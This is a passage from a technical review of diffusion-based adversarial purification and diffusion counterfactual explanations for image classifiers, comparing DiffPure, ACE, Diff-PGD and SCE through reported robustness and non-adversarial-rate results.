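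That rule is strict, because a picture with a 16% chance of being misclassified on each noise draw is classified correctly on all ten independent draws only about 17% of the time. This may be the right standard for a spam filter that lets people try again, but it isn't very informative about ACE, whose counterfactuals should flip the classifier's decision on nearly every draw.

In a more relevant test, Kassis and colleagues filtered several copies of each picture and took the majority decision, so a perturbation had to work on most copies. With majority voting, the defence was still partly robust to ordinary attacks with a fixed limit, but smooth, low-frequency perturbations spread over many pixels reduced accuracy to about 0%. The earlier calculation about brightening a whole picture suggested that smooth patterns would pass through the filter, and these experiments confirm that attackers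 can exploit them.

Kassis and colleagues explain the failures by arguing that attacks through the filter target the denoiser more than the classifier. The denoiser is a neural network with errors of its own, so an attacker can steer it towards outputs that no longer follow the distribution of natural pictures. In their formal proof, they treat the denoiser's weights as if they depended on the input, although in practice only the input changes. The proof establishes that such an attack optimises the output of the whole pipeline, which is ACE's stated aim, but it doesn't establish whether the optimised outputs look unnatural.

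Some evidence also suggests that the classifier's weaknesses matter. Nie and colleagues tried an attack that ignored the classifier and pushed the denoiser's output as far as possible from its input. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.0% under this attack and 75.9% when they used the same method to attack the denoiser and classifier together.

### How much of the protection is randomness?

The filter draws new noise every time it runs, so an attacker can't know exactly how it will change a picture. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked whether this uncertainty protects the classifier more than removing perturbations does.

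They first measured DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD attacks limited to 8/255. Accuracy was 89.3% without an attack and 69.0% when the attacker used one noise draw per step. Averaging the gradient over ten draws per step lowered it to 56.0%, and a longer attack with 20 draws per step lowered it to 48.9%, close to Lee and Kim's figure.

Averaging helps the attacker estimate a direction that works for a typical draw, but the attacker still doesn't know which draw the final test will use. Liu and colleagues therefore also gave the attacker the random numbers. They ran this test on two variants of DiffPure with a smaller diffusion network. The first adds fresh noise between denoising steps, as ACE does, and the second uses random noise only at the start. Against attacks that averaged over ten draws, the variants had accuracies of 47.3% and 42.2%.

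When the attacker knew the initial noise, the variant with no other randomness lost almost all its robustness. The variant that also adds fresh noise during denoising kept much of its robustness until the attacker knew that noise too, and then lost most of it. Yuezhang and Wei, who cite this experiment, report that 16.8% accuracy remained. These results suggest that the initial noise did not protect the classifier mainly by covering the perturbation. If it had, revealing it to the attacker should have affected both variants about equally, since both add it in the same way.

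Liu and colleagues conclude that these filters resist attacks mainly through randomness and are weak at removing adversarial perturbations. In their plots, the classifier's loss rose steeply in the direction that an attacker who knew the random numbers would choose, and much more gently in the direction found by averaging over random draws. Adversarial training removes the steep directions, leaving the loss fairly flat in every direction. With the diffusion filter, steep directions remain but change with each draw.

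They also showed that extra training on pictures containing adversarial perturbations made the denoiser better at removing them. This training raised DiffPure's accuracy from 56.0% to 62.1% in the ten-draw test. It also improved the variants' accuracy when the attacker knew the random numbers. So a network doesn't learn all it could about removing attacks from ordinary denoising training, which uses only Gaussian noise.

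Yuezhang and Wei (2025) ran similar experiments. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.9% when the attacker did not know the random draws, 59.3% when the attacker averaged over several draws, and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same fixed draws. On ImageNet, the figures were 63.7%, 59.0% and 29.5%, although those attacks used approximate gradients and may have been too weak. Yuezhang and Wei describe the accuracy that remains with fixed draws as genuine robustness and the rest as an effect of randomness, which would attribute about two thirds of the 71.9% to randomness. The remaining third is still a real improvement, since an ordinary classifier with no filter gets practically nothing right under such attacks.

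Yuezhang and Wei explain the random part geometrically. Around a clean picture, the perturbations of a given size that fool a classifier form a cap on a sphere, centred on the most effective direction. They tested this on 1,000 pictures without a filter, by gradually rotating a perturbation from a random direction to the adversarial one. For most pictures, accuracy dropped abruptly once the perturbation came close enough to the centre. With a filter, each noise draw has its own cap. A perturbation made for one draw usually misses the cap of another, and accuracy was 77.4% when they attacked one fixed draw and tested on a different one. Averaged attacks got closer to the centre of the test draw's cap, but their correlation with the best direction was only 0.17.

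The two studies have similar results and differ mostly in emphasis. Liu and colleagues stress how little protection remains once the draws are known, while Yuezhang and Wei stress that some does remain. Even so, a filter that draws its noise in secret does restrict an attacker, because the perturbation has to work for many draws. One that succeeds against a single known draw may exploit a peculiarity of that draw and be harmless otherwise. The low-frequency attacks show, however, that some perturbations can work for many draws.

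### Does the filtered picture return to the clean one?

As mentioned earlier, Yuezhang and Wei found that filtering left attacked CIFAR-10 pictures more than three times as far from the clean versions as they had been before. The result doesn't depend on measuring distance pixel by pixel, since the attacked pictures' score on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical, also fell from 0.965 to 0.796 after filtering. Distances also grew on ImageNet, and when the perturbation was random noise instead of an attack. Nie and colleagues wrote that their purified pictures matched the clean ones, which may still be true by eye.

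The claim about distributions holds up better. FID between the attacked and clean collections fell after filtering, as expected from the theorem. But across filters and noise levels, a lower FID did not reliably go with better accuracy under attack, so a filter can make images statistically more natural without making the classifier much more robust.

The filter can protect the classifier without restoring the picture because it shrinks the difference between the clean and attacked versions. At step 100, 23% of the difference remains, so a perturbation of 8/255 has roughly the same effect as one of 1.8/255 would without the filter. Yuezhang and Wei estimated how large a perturbation makes the classifier fail, then used the shrinkage to predict an accuracy under attack of 26.0%. They measured 23.7%. For a filter that adds no fresh noise between steps, they predicted 10.6% and measured 10.9%.

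This account also explains why protection rises with the noise level. The accuracies below are for attacks with known, fixed noise draws.

| Noise added up to step (of 1,000) | Fresh noise between denoising steps | No fresh noise between steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 8.6% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 23.7% | 10.9% |
| 150 | 35.3% | 15.6% |

Step 50 corresponds roughly to ACE's noise level for driving scenes, and step 100 to its level for CelebA. The percentages may not apply directly to those datasets, because CIFAR-10 pictures have only 32 by 32 pixels. A smooth perturbation covers more pixels in a larger picture, so the noise averages out more and may protect the picture less. Still, the trend is a reason to trust the filter least on the driving scenes.

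*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found similar results when it mapped how the response to small perturbations changed after purification. In most places the filter had weakened or redirected the perturbation, and in fewer places it had removed the effect completely. The paper concludes that purification rarely works by undoing a perturbation to recover the original input.

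Other recent defences no longer try to stay as close as possible to the input. Nguyen and colleagues add more noise than DiffPure, then correct the picture so that its distance from the original falls between a minimum and a maximum. They set a minimum because the classifier gets many points immediately around an attacked picture wrong. Their defence reached 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255, about two points above the previous best. That figure may overstate the defence's robustness, because AutoAttack was the weaker test in Lee and Kim's comparison, where DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.6% under AutoAttack and 46.8% under PGD. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that extra noise helps partly by misleading attackers who rely on the diffusion model's estimates, which fits Liu and colleagues' emphasis on randomness.

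In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) combine denoisers at several noise levels. Their method starts from a high-noise version and adds back some of the difference between it and a low-noise one, to restore details that identify the class. This improved accuracy under several attacks that accounted for the denoising, but perturbations limited by Euclidean distance were harder to remove than those with a limit per colour value. They attribute this to the smoother, more widely spread distortions that Euclidean-limited attacks can produce.

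### From defences to ACE

ACE uses one fresh noise draw per step, so the closest match among Liu and colleagues' tests is the one in which DiffPure kept 69.0% accuracy, though ACE runs for 50 steps and that test ran for 20. The test with known random numbers is a poor match because ACE never optimises against a fixed draw. In the ablation on CelebA smiles, a new pass through the shortened filter undid only about 3 flips in 10,000, which confirms that ACE's changes don't depend on a particular draw.

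So the most worrying figures, 16.8% and 23.7%, don't apply directly to ACE. Redrawing the noise rules out many fragile perturbations, but not the smooth ones that defeated majority voting.

Using few denoising steps also lowers accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested five steps over the first tenth of the noise process, the same arrangement ACE uses for CelebA. Cutting the number of steps from 100 to five lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures from 85.9% to 49.5% and accuracy under attack from 47.3% to 21.8%. In *ADBM*, the same reduction lowered clean accuracy from 90.5% to 68.8% and accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 31.3%.

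Most of this loss occurs even without an attack, because the shortened filter changes the class of many clean pictures. Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy roughly measures the rest. This ratio falls from 55% to 44% in Liu and colleagues' figures and from 51% to 45% in *ADBM*, so protection against attacks weakens only moderately. The damage to clean pictures may be smaller in ACE, where the noise was adjusted until filtering left the classification unchanged. A filter that adds no fresh noise between steps avoids the problem almost entirely. In *ADBM*, such a filter had 92.4% clean accuracy and 42.2% accuracy under attack with only five steps.

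The largest difference is the size of the change. Tests of defences usually allow 4/255 or 8/255 per colour value, while ACE's 50 steps allow up to 50/255. If the filter shrank a change of that size to 23%, as it did with small random changes on CIFAR-10, about 11/255 would remain, which is more than the 8/255 that reduces an unprotected classifier's accuracy to zero. This estimate is rough because the shrinkage may differ for large changes and for faces, and because ACE's distance penalty favours changes smaller than the maximum. Still, the filter's ability to withstand small perturbations is weak evidence that it can withstand changes as large as ACE allows. With changes that large, ACE could flip nearly every picture either by adding real features or by getting an adversarial pattern through the denoiser.

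The defence experiments can't separate these possibilities. They count every wrong answer as a failure of the filter, because the limit keeps the input looking almost unchanged, and they don't record whether a person looking at the filtered picture would agree with the classifier's new answer. In some of those failures, the denoiser may have turned a faint change in the input into a visible feature of the other class, which is what ACE needs it to do.

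## Can a realistic, denoised image still be an adversarial example?

Whether a picture with a visible feature of the new class can still be adversarial depends on what the word means, and researchers use it in at least three ways:

- A flip is *invisible* if a person cannot see what changed.
- A flip is *wrong* if the picture's true class is the same as before, so that the classifier's new answer is a mistake.
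- A flip is *weight-specific* if it depends on accidents of one set of weights, so that a network trained on the same data from different random starting values would not change its answer.

An ordinary PGD attack on a photograph usually makes an invisible change that flips the classifier's label to a wrong one, and the flip is often specific to that classifier's weights. These three properties can occur separately. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "natural adversarial samples" for unaltered photographs that a classifier gets wrong. Its example is a shark lying on sand, which a classifier may fail to recognise if it has learned to identify sharks by the ocean around them. Other classifiers often make the same mistake, even though their weights differ.

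The attack in the earlier model with 10,000 weak features is the opposite case, because the change is invisible but the classifier's new answer is right. After the attack, the probability that a typical example still belongs to its old class is only about 3 in 10 million. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) object that the model of Tsipras and colleagues allows the attacker to change the true label in this way.

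ACE's filter deals most directly with invisible changes, since it suppresses most of the noise from an ordinary attack. But nothing in ACE's objective refers to the true class, and it contains only one set of weights, $\theta$, so the changes have to work for many noise draws but only one classifier. In a hair-colour task in *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026), for example, only 44.4% of the flips found with the original classifier's gradients were non-adversarial by the second-classifier test.

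### Are counterfactuals and adversarial examples the same thing?

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ in what the changed features mean to people. For example, a higher salary is meaningful to a loan applicant in a way that a slight change to one pixel's colour value is not to anyone.

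Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, answers with a thought experiment. Imagine a classifier that is right about every picture that has a true class. One can still ask it for counterfactuals, and for a handwritten 3 the search might return a similar-looking 9. But nobody can fool this classifier, so it has no adversarial examples, and the two concepts must differ. In his definitions, a counterfactual $c$ is the nearest input with a different answer:

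$$d(c, x) \text{ is minimal subject to } f(c) \neq f(x),$$

where $f$ gives the classifier's decision. An adversarial example $a$ only has to be near, but the answer has to be wrong:

$$d(a, x) < \epsilon, \qquad f(a) \neq f(x), \qquad f(a) \neq y_{\text{true}}(a).$$

A realistic image can still be adversarial, because neither definition mentions realism. A natural-looking picture from ACE is adversarial in Freiesleben's sense if the original face was serious, the new face is still serious and the classifier now labels it "smiling". If the new face is really smiling, the picture is not adversarial, however small the change. Freiesleben's definition covers only inputs that have a true class, so it doesn't apply when people disagree about the class, such as whether a half-smile is a smile or a face of 45 is old.

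ACE's pictures also fall short of Freiesleben's strict definition of a counterfactual. As Bender and colleagues note, ACE typically runs for a fixed number of steps, so it may continue after the decision has flipped. Freiesleben illustrates the problem with a refused loan applicant who is shown two alternatives, identical except that the one farther from her original application also changes her gender. If gender has no effect on the decision, the farther alternative will make her wrongly think that it did. ACE's distance penalty discourages such unnecessary changes but doesn't rule them out.

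Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, show how little the search itself distinguishes the two, even when a generative model keeps the results realistic. They compare C-CHVAE, a method for producing realistic counterfactuals, with an attack designed to produce natural adversarial examples. Both turn the input into a code with a network $I$, change the code by $\delta$, and turn it back into an input with a generator $G$. If they use the same networks and every feature may change, both solve

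$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f\big(G(I(x)+\delta)\big) \neq f(x).$$

The experiments used records of people's incomes and of defendants in bail cases. For each person, Pawelczyk and colleagues ranked the features by how much each method changed them. The rankings from C-CHVAE and the natural attack had average correlations of 0.90 to 1.00, compared with 0.63 to 0.86 between C-CHVAE and two ordinary gradient attacks. So restricting the search to realistic inputs changes the result, but it changes an attack in the same way as an explanation. The data were tables with a modest number of features, so these experiments don't show whether the same is true of images.

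### Adversarial examples on the image manifold

If adversarial examples were always off the manifold, a perfect projection onto it would remove them all. Stutz and colleagues tested this on images of the letters A to J, made by rotating, stretching and shifting characters from 1,000 fonts. Because they knew exactly how each image was generated, they could take any attacked image and find the nearest one that the same process could produce.

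For ordinary PGD attacks, the nearest picture on the manifold was almost always the original. The attack had moved the picture nearly perpendicular to the manifold, so projecting it back undid the whole change. Results were similar for handwritten characters, although the team could only approximate that manifold from each picture's 50 nearest neighbours. Perpendicular attacks are the best case for a denoiser, which fits the success of diffusion purification against attacks computed without the filter.

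They then attacked the generator's settings instead of the pixels, so that every candidate was a picture the generator could produce. Such a picture $\tilde{x}$ counts as an on-manifold adversarial example if the classifier no longer gives the original class $y$ but $y$ is still the most probable class in the true data distribution:

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for every } y' \neq y.$$

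Realistic adversarial examples existed, but they were much harder to find than ordinary ones. On the letters, the attack used simple transformations such as rotation. In other datasets, it removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, which made the classifier mislabel the image.

Projection onto the manifold of realistic pictures cannot remove an adversarial example that already lies on it, because the nearest point on the manifold is the picture itself. A filter that did alter such an example would also have to alter some genuine pictures. ACE's filter changes pictures slightly because it adds noise, but a better denoiser would change realistic pictures less, so better denoising would not solve this problem.

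Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, mistakes on pictures that could have turned up in the test set. When they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. For ACE, this suggests that a more accurate classifier has fewer on-manifold errors to find, but that robustness to ordinary attacks is a poor indicator of how many there are.

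The images in these experiments were small, and the largest were faces of 56 by 48 pixels. The team had to learn the manifold from data for everything except the letters. The generator was poor on faces, and most of the on-manifold face examples did not look very realistic. The experiments therefore show that such examples exist, but not how common they are among ACE's results.

Stutz and colleagues warn that an attack can turn a 5 into a real 6, which is the kind of change a counterfactual should ideally make. They exclude such cases by using a separate generator for each class, which keeps the image within its original class. ACE's diffusion model has no such restriction, so its attack can reach the target class either by really changing the face or by exploiting a mistake in the classifier.

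### The same search with the opposite purpose

Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, built an attack that is strikingly similar to ACE. Their method, Diff-PGD, also attacks a classifier through a diffusion filter, but its purpose is to make adversarial images that look natural. Its objective is

$$\max_{x'} \; L\big(\theta, F_\tau(x'), y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

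where $y$ is the true class and $\epsilon$ limits the change to each colour value. The noise levels below use the same illustrative schedule as before.

| | ACE on ImageNet | Diff-PGD on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A change that explains the decision | A natural-looking picture that the classifier gets wrong |
| Loss on the filtered picture | Lowered for a chosen class | Raised for the true class |
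| Largest change to a colour value during the attack | 50/255, plus a distance penalty | 16/255, with no distance penalty |
| Illustrative noise | 92/255 | 26/255 |
| Stopping rule | 50 steps | 10 steps |
| Success rate | 47% to 97% | Close to 100% |

The success rates are not directly comparable because ACE had to reach one particular class, such as "zebra", while Diff-PGD succeeded if it reached any of the 999 wrong classes.

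Xue and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation. It replaces the denoiser's derivative with a constant, so the denoiser no longer reshapes the gradient. This version still succeeded on 98.8% to 100% of the pictures, so a high success rate does not show that the denoiser has turned the classifier's gradient into something meaningful, at least at this low noise level.

The changes from Diff-PGD were smoother than those from PGD and followed the objects in the picture more closely. In a survey, 87 people saw clean, PGD and Diff-PGD versions of ten photographs and picked those that looked realistic. They chose the Diff-PGD versions more often than the PGD versions. Participants judged only realism, not what the pictures showed, so the survey does not establish whether they would have agreed with the classifier's new answers. Because the changes were limited to 16/255, most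 of the pictures presumably still showed the original object.

The most useful comparison for ACE combines a stronger filter with other classifiers. Xue and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50, then filtered the attacked pictures again at roughly the noise level ACE uses for CelebA. Plain PGD still fooled the ResNet-50 on 35% of them. Diff-PGD fooled it on 88% when this filter was applied to its unfiltered output, and on 72% when applied to its already filtered output. The already filtered pictures fooled four other networks behind the same filter only 36% or 37% of the time. About half of the flips that survived stronger denoising therefore seem to have been specific to the ResNet-50. The comparison gives no error rate for clean pictures after filtering, so some of the misclassifications may have nothing to do with the attack.

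Diff-PGD shows that an attack through a denoiser can produce natural-looking pictures for which the classifier's answers are probably wrong and often specific to its weights. ACE uses stronger noise and makes larger changes, so it can more easily add stripes or fur, and its published ImageNet examples contain both. But its objective doesn't require such features. Collins and colleagues suggest why this kind of search may reach the desired answer without adding them. They note that when an ordinary classifier steers a diffusion model, the result is often a coherent picture that doesn't show the desired class. They hypothesize that the diffusion model pulls the picture towards the manifold of real images while the classifier pulls it towards the nearest region with the desired answer. The two forces can then balance in a pocket of adversarial examples imperceptibly close to real images.

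### Traffic-light colours on buildings

ACE put traffic-light colours on buildings in some driving scenes, with both distance penalties, according to the captions in the *Supplementary Material* to the ACE paper. These scenes are a hard case for all three meanings, for example if a small red patch on a wall changes the classifier's answer to "slow down".

The change is nearly invisible until someone enlarges the picture. The classifier's prediction is probably wrong, because a red patch on a wall gives a driver no reason to slow down. Freiesleben suggests treating adversarial examples as small changes to causally irrelevant features that unjustly influence the prediction, a description that fits this case well.

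The ACE paper did not test these images on a second driving classifier, so it is unknown whether the flip depends on the first classifier's particular weights. There is some reason to expect that other classifiers would react too, because red lights and slowing cars occur together in the training data, and several networks could learn to respond to red spots regardless of their location. Collins and colleagues observe that natural adversarial samples often contain elements of the wrong class, and that classifiers tend to learn the same misleading cues independently. But a coloured patch can also contain a faint pattern that affects only one network, and the filter, which is weakest on driving scenes, might not remove it.

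If the patch's red colour causes the flip, the patch both fools the classifier and exposes a real weakness, and a neon sign or a red lamp in a window might have the same effect on the road. If a hidden pattern causes the flip, the classifier still has a weakness, but it would be wrong to say that it mistakes red spots for traffic lights. To find out which is the cause, one could paint plain red spots of the same size on buildings in many unaltered scenes, with grey and blue spots for comparison, and count how often the decision changes.

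Jeanneret and colleagues do not regard such results as failures. Their project page lists creating natural adversarial examples and finding weaknesses among ACE's abilities, and they describe high cheekbones as "a realistic adversarial feature" for the smile classifier. Freiesleben likewise thinks misclassified counterfactuals can help people contest decisions and find bugs. Stutz and colleagues used on-manifold adversarial examples to train classifiers, which lowered the test error clearly on the letters and less clearly on harder datasets.

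This is a good reply to the objection that a wrong answer makes a counterfactual worthless. For someone debugging a classifier, a realistic mistake is often more useful than a correct answer. But the mistake is an explanation only if the person can identify its cause. If a natural-looking face gets a new label for no apparent reason, the person learns that the classifier can fail but not what to fix. Even when the cause is clear, the explanation is limited. The red patch would show that adding red is enough to change the decision, but not which parts of the original street scene had led the classifier to answer "forward".

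### Telling a visible cause from a hidden one

The simplest test is to run the counterfactual through the denoiser again with fresh noise. If the label flip usually disappears, it depended on particular noise draws. ACE's flips on CelebA smiles passed this test, but smooth perturbations can pass it too, and a classifier's mistake on an on-manifold image can persist over any number of draws.

A separately trained denoiser, as suggested earlier for ACE's ablation, is a harder test. It may also weaken genuine features, so the test needs a control on unattacked pictures. If the flip remains, the first denoiser's errors probably did not cause it, but the classifier's answer may still be wrong.

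Showing the picture to another classifier directly tests whether the flip depends on the first classifier's particular weights. However, a classifier trained independently on the original labels may not use a feature that the classifier under study does use, so if its prediction doesn't flip, that is no objection to the explanation. Bender and colleagues reduce this problem by training the second network to imitate the first. The imitation can also be inaccurate, and Freiesleben warns that explanations based on such substitutes may mislead. Even if both classifiers flip, the reason may not be valid, because two networks can share a shortcut, as in the shark example.

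None of these tests isolates the part of the change that a person can see. A test could do so by describing the visible change and then recreating it without the classifier's gradient, either by painting it into the original or by taking a new photograph. Jeanneret and colleagues' photographs of a frown and of high cheekbones are small tests of this kind. If the recreated picture flips the decision, the visible change is sufficient. If it doesn't, the original flip may have had a hidden cause, or the copy may have missed a visible detail such as the exact shape of the mouth.

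The reverse experiment would restore the original mouth and keep all the other changes. If the decision still flips, the change to the mouth was not necessary. If both versions flip the decision, the picture contains a visible cause and a hidden one, and the explanation is true but incomplete. Thresholding the changes by size, as ACE's mask does, is a poor substitute for this experiment because a faint pattern can lie inside the visibly changed area.

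Checking whether the classifier's new answer is wrong requires showing the counterfactuals to people who don't know the target class and asking what they see. If most say "smiling", the attack has changed the face as intended, though the classifier may still have reacted to something else in the picture.

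## Do the counterfactuals hold for a second classifier and reveal planted shortcuts?

Bender and colleagues (2025) tested whether ACE's counterfactuals also change the prediction of a second classifier that imitates the first, and whether they help repair classifiers that rely on a planted shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. ACE did very well on the ordinary smile task and much worse on most others.

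### Why a realistic flip may exploit a quirk

A classifier can respond erratically even to changes along the image manifold. According to Bender and colleagues, ACE, DiME and similar methods have no safeguard against this. A search that accepts any realistic image the classifier assigns to the target class may find one of these erratic responses, and a person would learn little from it about how the classifier usually behaves.

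As an invented example, take a row of realistic faces in which the width of the smile, $s$, rises from 0 to 1. The classifier answers "smiling" when the score

$$f(s) = (s - 0.5) + 0.2\,\sin(40s)$$

is positive. The first part is a sensible rule, that faces above 0.5 are smiling, and the second part is a meaningless ripple. A search that starts at $s = 0.30$ and follows the gradient upwards flips the decision at about 0.34, on a face that is still fairly serious. A search that starts at 0.15 gets stuck on top of a ripple at about 0.20, where the score is still negative. Every face in the row is realistic, so even a perfect diffusion filter would not solve either problem. Averaging the score over the width of one ripple would, because the ripple cancels out and both searches then continue to 0.5.

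The example also suggests testing counterfactuals on a second classifier. If that classifier learned the same rule but has its ripples in random places, it would classify the face at 0.34 as smiling only about one time in five, but would usually do so for a face with a broad smile.

### How SCE changes the search

Bender and colleagues built their own method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), on top of ACE. It keeps the diffusion filter but computes the gradient on a smoothed imitation of the classifier under study. Averaging the original's gradient over many nearby pictures at every step would take too much computation, so they train a network $\hat f$ that is smooth to begin with. *SCE-LITE-HQ*, which adapts the method to large pretrained image generators, gives the training objective as

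$$\min_{\hat f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat f(x)\,\|\,f(x)\big) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{MixUp}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{LS}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{Adv}} \Big].$$

The first term is smallest when the imitation gives the same probabilities as the original. MixUp trains the imitation on blends of two pictures, with their labels blended in the same proportion, so that its output changes steadily from one picture to the other. Label smoothing (LS) replaces targets of 100% with slightly lower ones to discourage overconfidence. The last term is adversarial training. The imitation also uses activation functions that have a slope everywhere, so the search is less likely to reach a region with no gradient.

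Each iteration of SCE then works as follows:

1. Add noise to the current picture, denoise it, and change the picture along the imitation's gradient, computed through the denoiser.
2. Block changes that repeat an earlier counterfactual for the same picture.
3. Restore the original pixels where little has changed, as ACE's refinement does.
4. Show the result to the original classifier, and stop if its decision has flipped by a set margin.

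ACE refines the picture only once, after the search, and that refinement can undo a flip. SCE refines at every iteration, so the picture that passes the final check is already refined. The second step forces varied results. For example, if one counterfactual removes a person's bow tie, the next has to keep the bow tie and change something else.

Adversarial training raises the main objection to attacking robust classifiers again, that the result explains a different network. SCE partly addresses this by requiring the counterfactual to flip the original classifier's decision. In the earlier model with 10,000 weak features, a smoothed imitation would probably direct the search to the one strong feature. Changing that feature would not flip the original's decision, so SCE would return no counterfactual rather than a false one. But if the original relies on both kinds of feature, SCE will tend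 to show only those that remain after smoothing.

### ACE's flips on a second classifier

To find out whether a flip is specific to one set of weights, Bender and colleagues train a new imitation of the classifier under study from different random starting weights. The non-adversarial rate is

$$\mathrm{NA} = \frac{\text{flips that also put the second classifier in the target class}}{\text{all flips of the classifier under study}}.$$

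NA leaves out failed attempts, so a method can score 100% even if it flips very few pictures. Multiplying NA by the flip rate gives the share of all attempts that succeed on both classifiers.

The tests used four kinds of pictures:

- ordinary CelebA faces, which the classifier sorts by smile or by blond hair;
- CelebA faces with an artificial copyright tag in the bottom right corner, which is correlated with smiling;
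- Square, a synthetic dataset in which the label is the brightness of a small square but the brightness of the background usually matches it;
- Camelyon17, microscope images of tissue, in a selection where all the malignant samples come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

The classifier was a ResNet-18, a small standard network, in all tests but one, which used a vision transformer (ViT), a different architecture. The columns headed "both" show the products of the published rates.

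| Task | ACE flip rate | ACE NA | ACE both | SCE flip rate | SCE NA | SCE both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 99.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 81.0% | 92.6% | 75.0% |
| Blond hair | 51.0% | 80.4% | 41.0% | 91.0% | 97.8% | 89.0% |
| Smile with tag | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% |
| Smile with tag, ViT | 59.0% | 54.6% | 32.2% | 66.5% | 63.9% | 42.5% |
| Square | 3.4% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 100.0% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
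| Camelyon17 | 56.5% | 29.2% | 16.5% | 53.0% | 100.0% | 53.0% |

On the smile task, nearly all of ACE's flips carry over to a network that the attack never used, and ACE beats SCE on both rates. Its NA of 98% makes it very unlikely that its changes on this task mostly depend on quirks of one network's weights. However, smiles were one of the main tasks in the original ACE paper, and the success does not extend to the other tasks. Fewer than one in five attempts succeed on both classifiers with the copyright tag, and about one in six on Camelyon17. For roughly seven in ten of ACE's Camelyon17 flips, the second classifier's prediction does not change.

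Sampling error is too small to explain these gaps. The percentages for the tag are consistent with a sample of 200 pictures. If that was the sample size, ACE's 55.9% comes from 68 flips and has a standard error of about six points. Bender and colleagues write that SCE has the best NA on five of the six tasks. That count is correct only if we disregard ACE's 100% on Square, which would be reasonable because ACE flipped only 3.4% of the pictures there.

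DiME and its faster variant, FastDiME, also scored poorly. With the tag and a ResNet-18, their NA was 12.4% and 14.8%, well below ACE's. On Camelyon17 both did better than ACE, with 41.5% and 46.5% of attempts succeeding on both classifiers. Low scores are thus common among methods that use a diffusion model, and the ranking of the three older methods varies by task.

ACE's distance penalty may explain part of its difficulty. A smile takes up a small area, while hair, tissue staining and the background in Square cover much of the picture. When a classifier depends on the average brightness of a large background, the gradient at each colour value is small. ACE's $\ell_1$ penalty can then outweigh the gradient at every pixel, even though changing the whole background would flip the decision. Bender and colleagues included Square partly to test for such a bias towards small features. They also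 measured how often each method changed the feature the classifier mainly relied on, relative to how often it should have. ACE scored 36.7% on Square and 12.8% on Camelyon17, and SCE scored 103.9% and 64.8%.

The pictures raise doubts about both methods. According to Bender and colleagues, many of ACE's flipped pictures are hard to tell from the originals. SCE makes more obvious changes, but they are not always the right ones. In one example, it turned a smiling face into a "serious" one by drawing a black outline around the face, without changing the smile. A person would still call that face smiling, so the flip is wrong in the earlier sense.

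### Can two classifiers agree on an adversarial change?

A high NA rules out changes that depend on one network's weights, but it doesn't show that a person can see the change. In the model with 10,000 weak features, for example, any accurate imitation of the classifier must also use the average of those features, so the invisible attack would flip both networks and count as non-adversarial. Some adversarial patterns in real images also transfer between networks trained on the same data.

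A low NA can also be misleading, because the imitation's boundary differs slightly from the original's. A visible half-smile that barely crosses the original's boundary may not cross the imitation's, so a method that produces many borderline flips can look adversarial. This could affect ACE, because many of its smile counterfactuals are probably borderline. Bender and colleagues do not report how often the two classifiers agree on unaltered pictures, or on real pictures that the original classifies with the same low confidence. Without these controls, it is unclear how much of the shortfall from 100% is due to the imitation.

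The test may also favour SCE, because SCE follows the gradient of one imitation until the original classifier flips. Each of its successes was therefore made with one network's gradient and selected because it changed another network's prediction. The test then uses a further imitation, whereas ACE never has access to one. This is partly a merit of SCE, since smoothing is supposed to produce changes that don't depend on particular weights. But if imitations resemble one another more than they resemble the original, because they all learned from its outputs, SCE gains an advantage unrelated to the quality of its explanations. A fairer comparison would add human judges and networks with other architectures trained on the original labels.

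### What each part of SCE contributes

SCE contains the same kind of filter as ACE, so removing it from SCE directly tests whether the filter is useful. Bender and colleagues ran this ablation on Square.

| Version of SCE | Flip rate | NA | Both | Diversity | Gain from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 95.5 | 93.4% |
| Without the diffusion filter | 48.5% | 41.4% | 20.1% | 74.8 | 32.8% |
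| Without smoothing | 2.0% | 50.0% | 1.0% | 37.0 | 0.0% |
| Without sparsity | 100.0% | 93.6% | 93.6% | 6.5 | 68.7% |
| Without forced variety | 98.0% | 89.0% | 87.2% | 7.4 | 89.9% |

Without the filter, fewer than half of the attempts succeed, and most of the flips fail on the second classifier. The imitation is adversarially trained both with and without the filter, so smoothing can't replace the filter. This is strong evidence that a diffusion filter removes adversarial changes that would otherwise dominate the search.

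The filter needs smoothing just as much. Without smoothing, it flips only 2% of the pictures, close to ACE's 3.4% on the same dataset. The NA of 50% for this version comes from too few flips to be meaningful. The similar flip rates suggest that ACE fails on Square mainly because its search gets stuck, like the search on top of the ripple, and not because it finds adversarial patterns. On Camelyon17, ACE instead produces many flips that the second classifier rejects.

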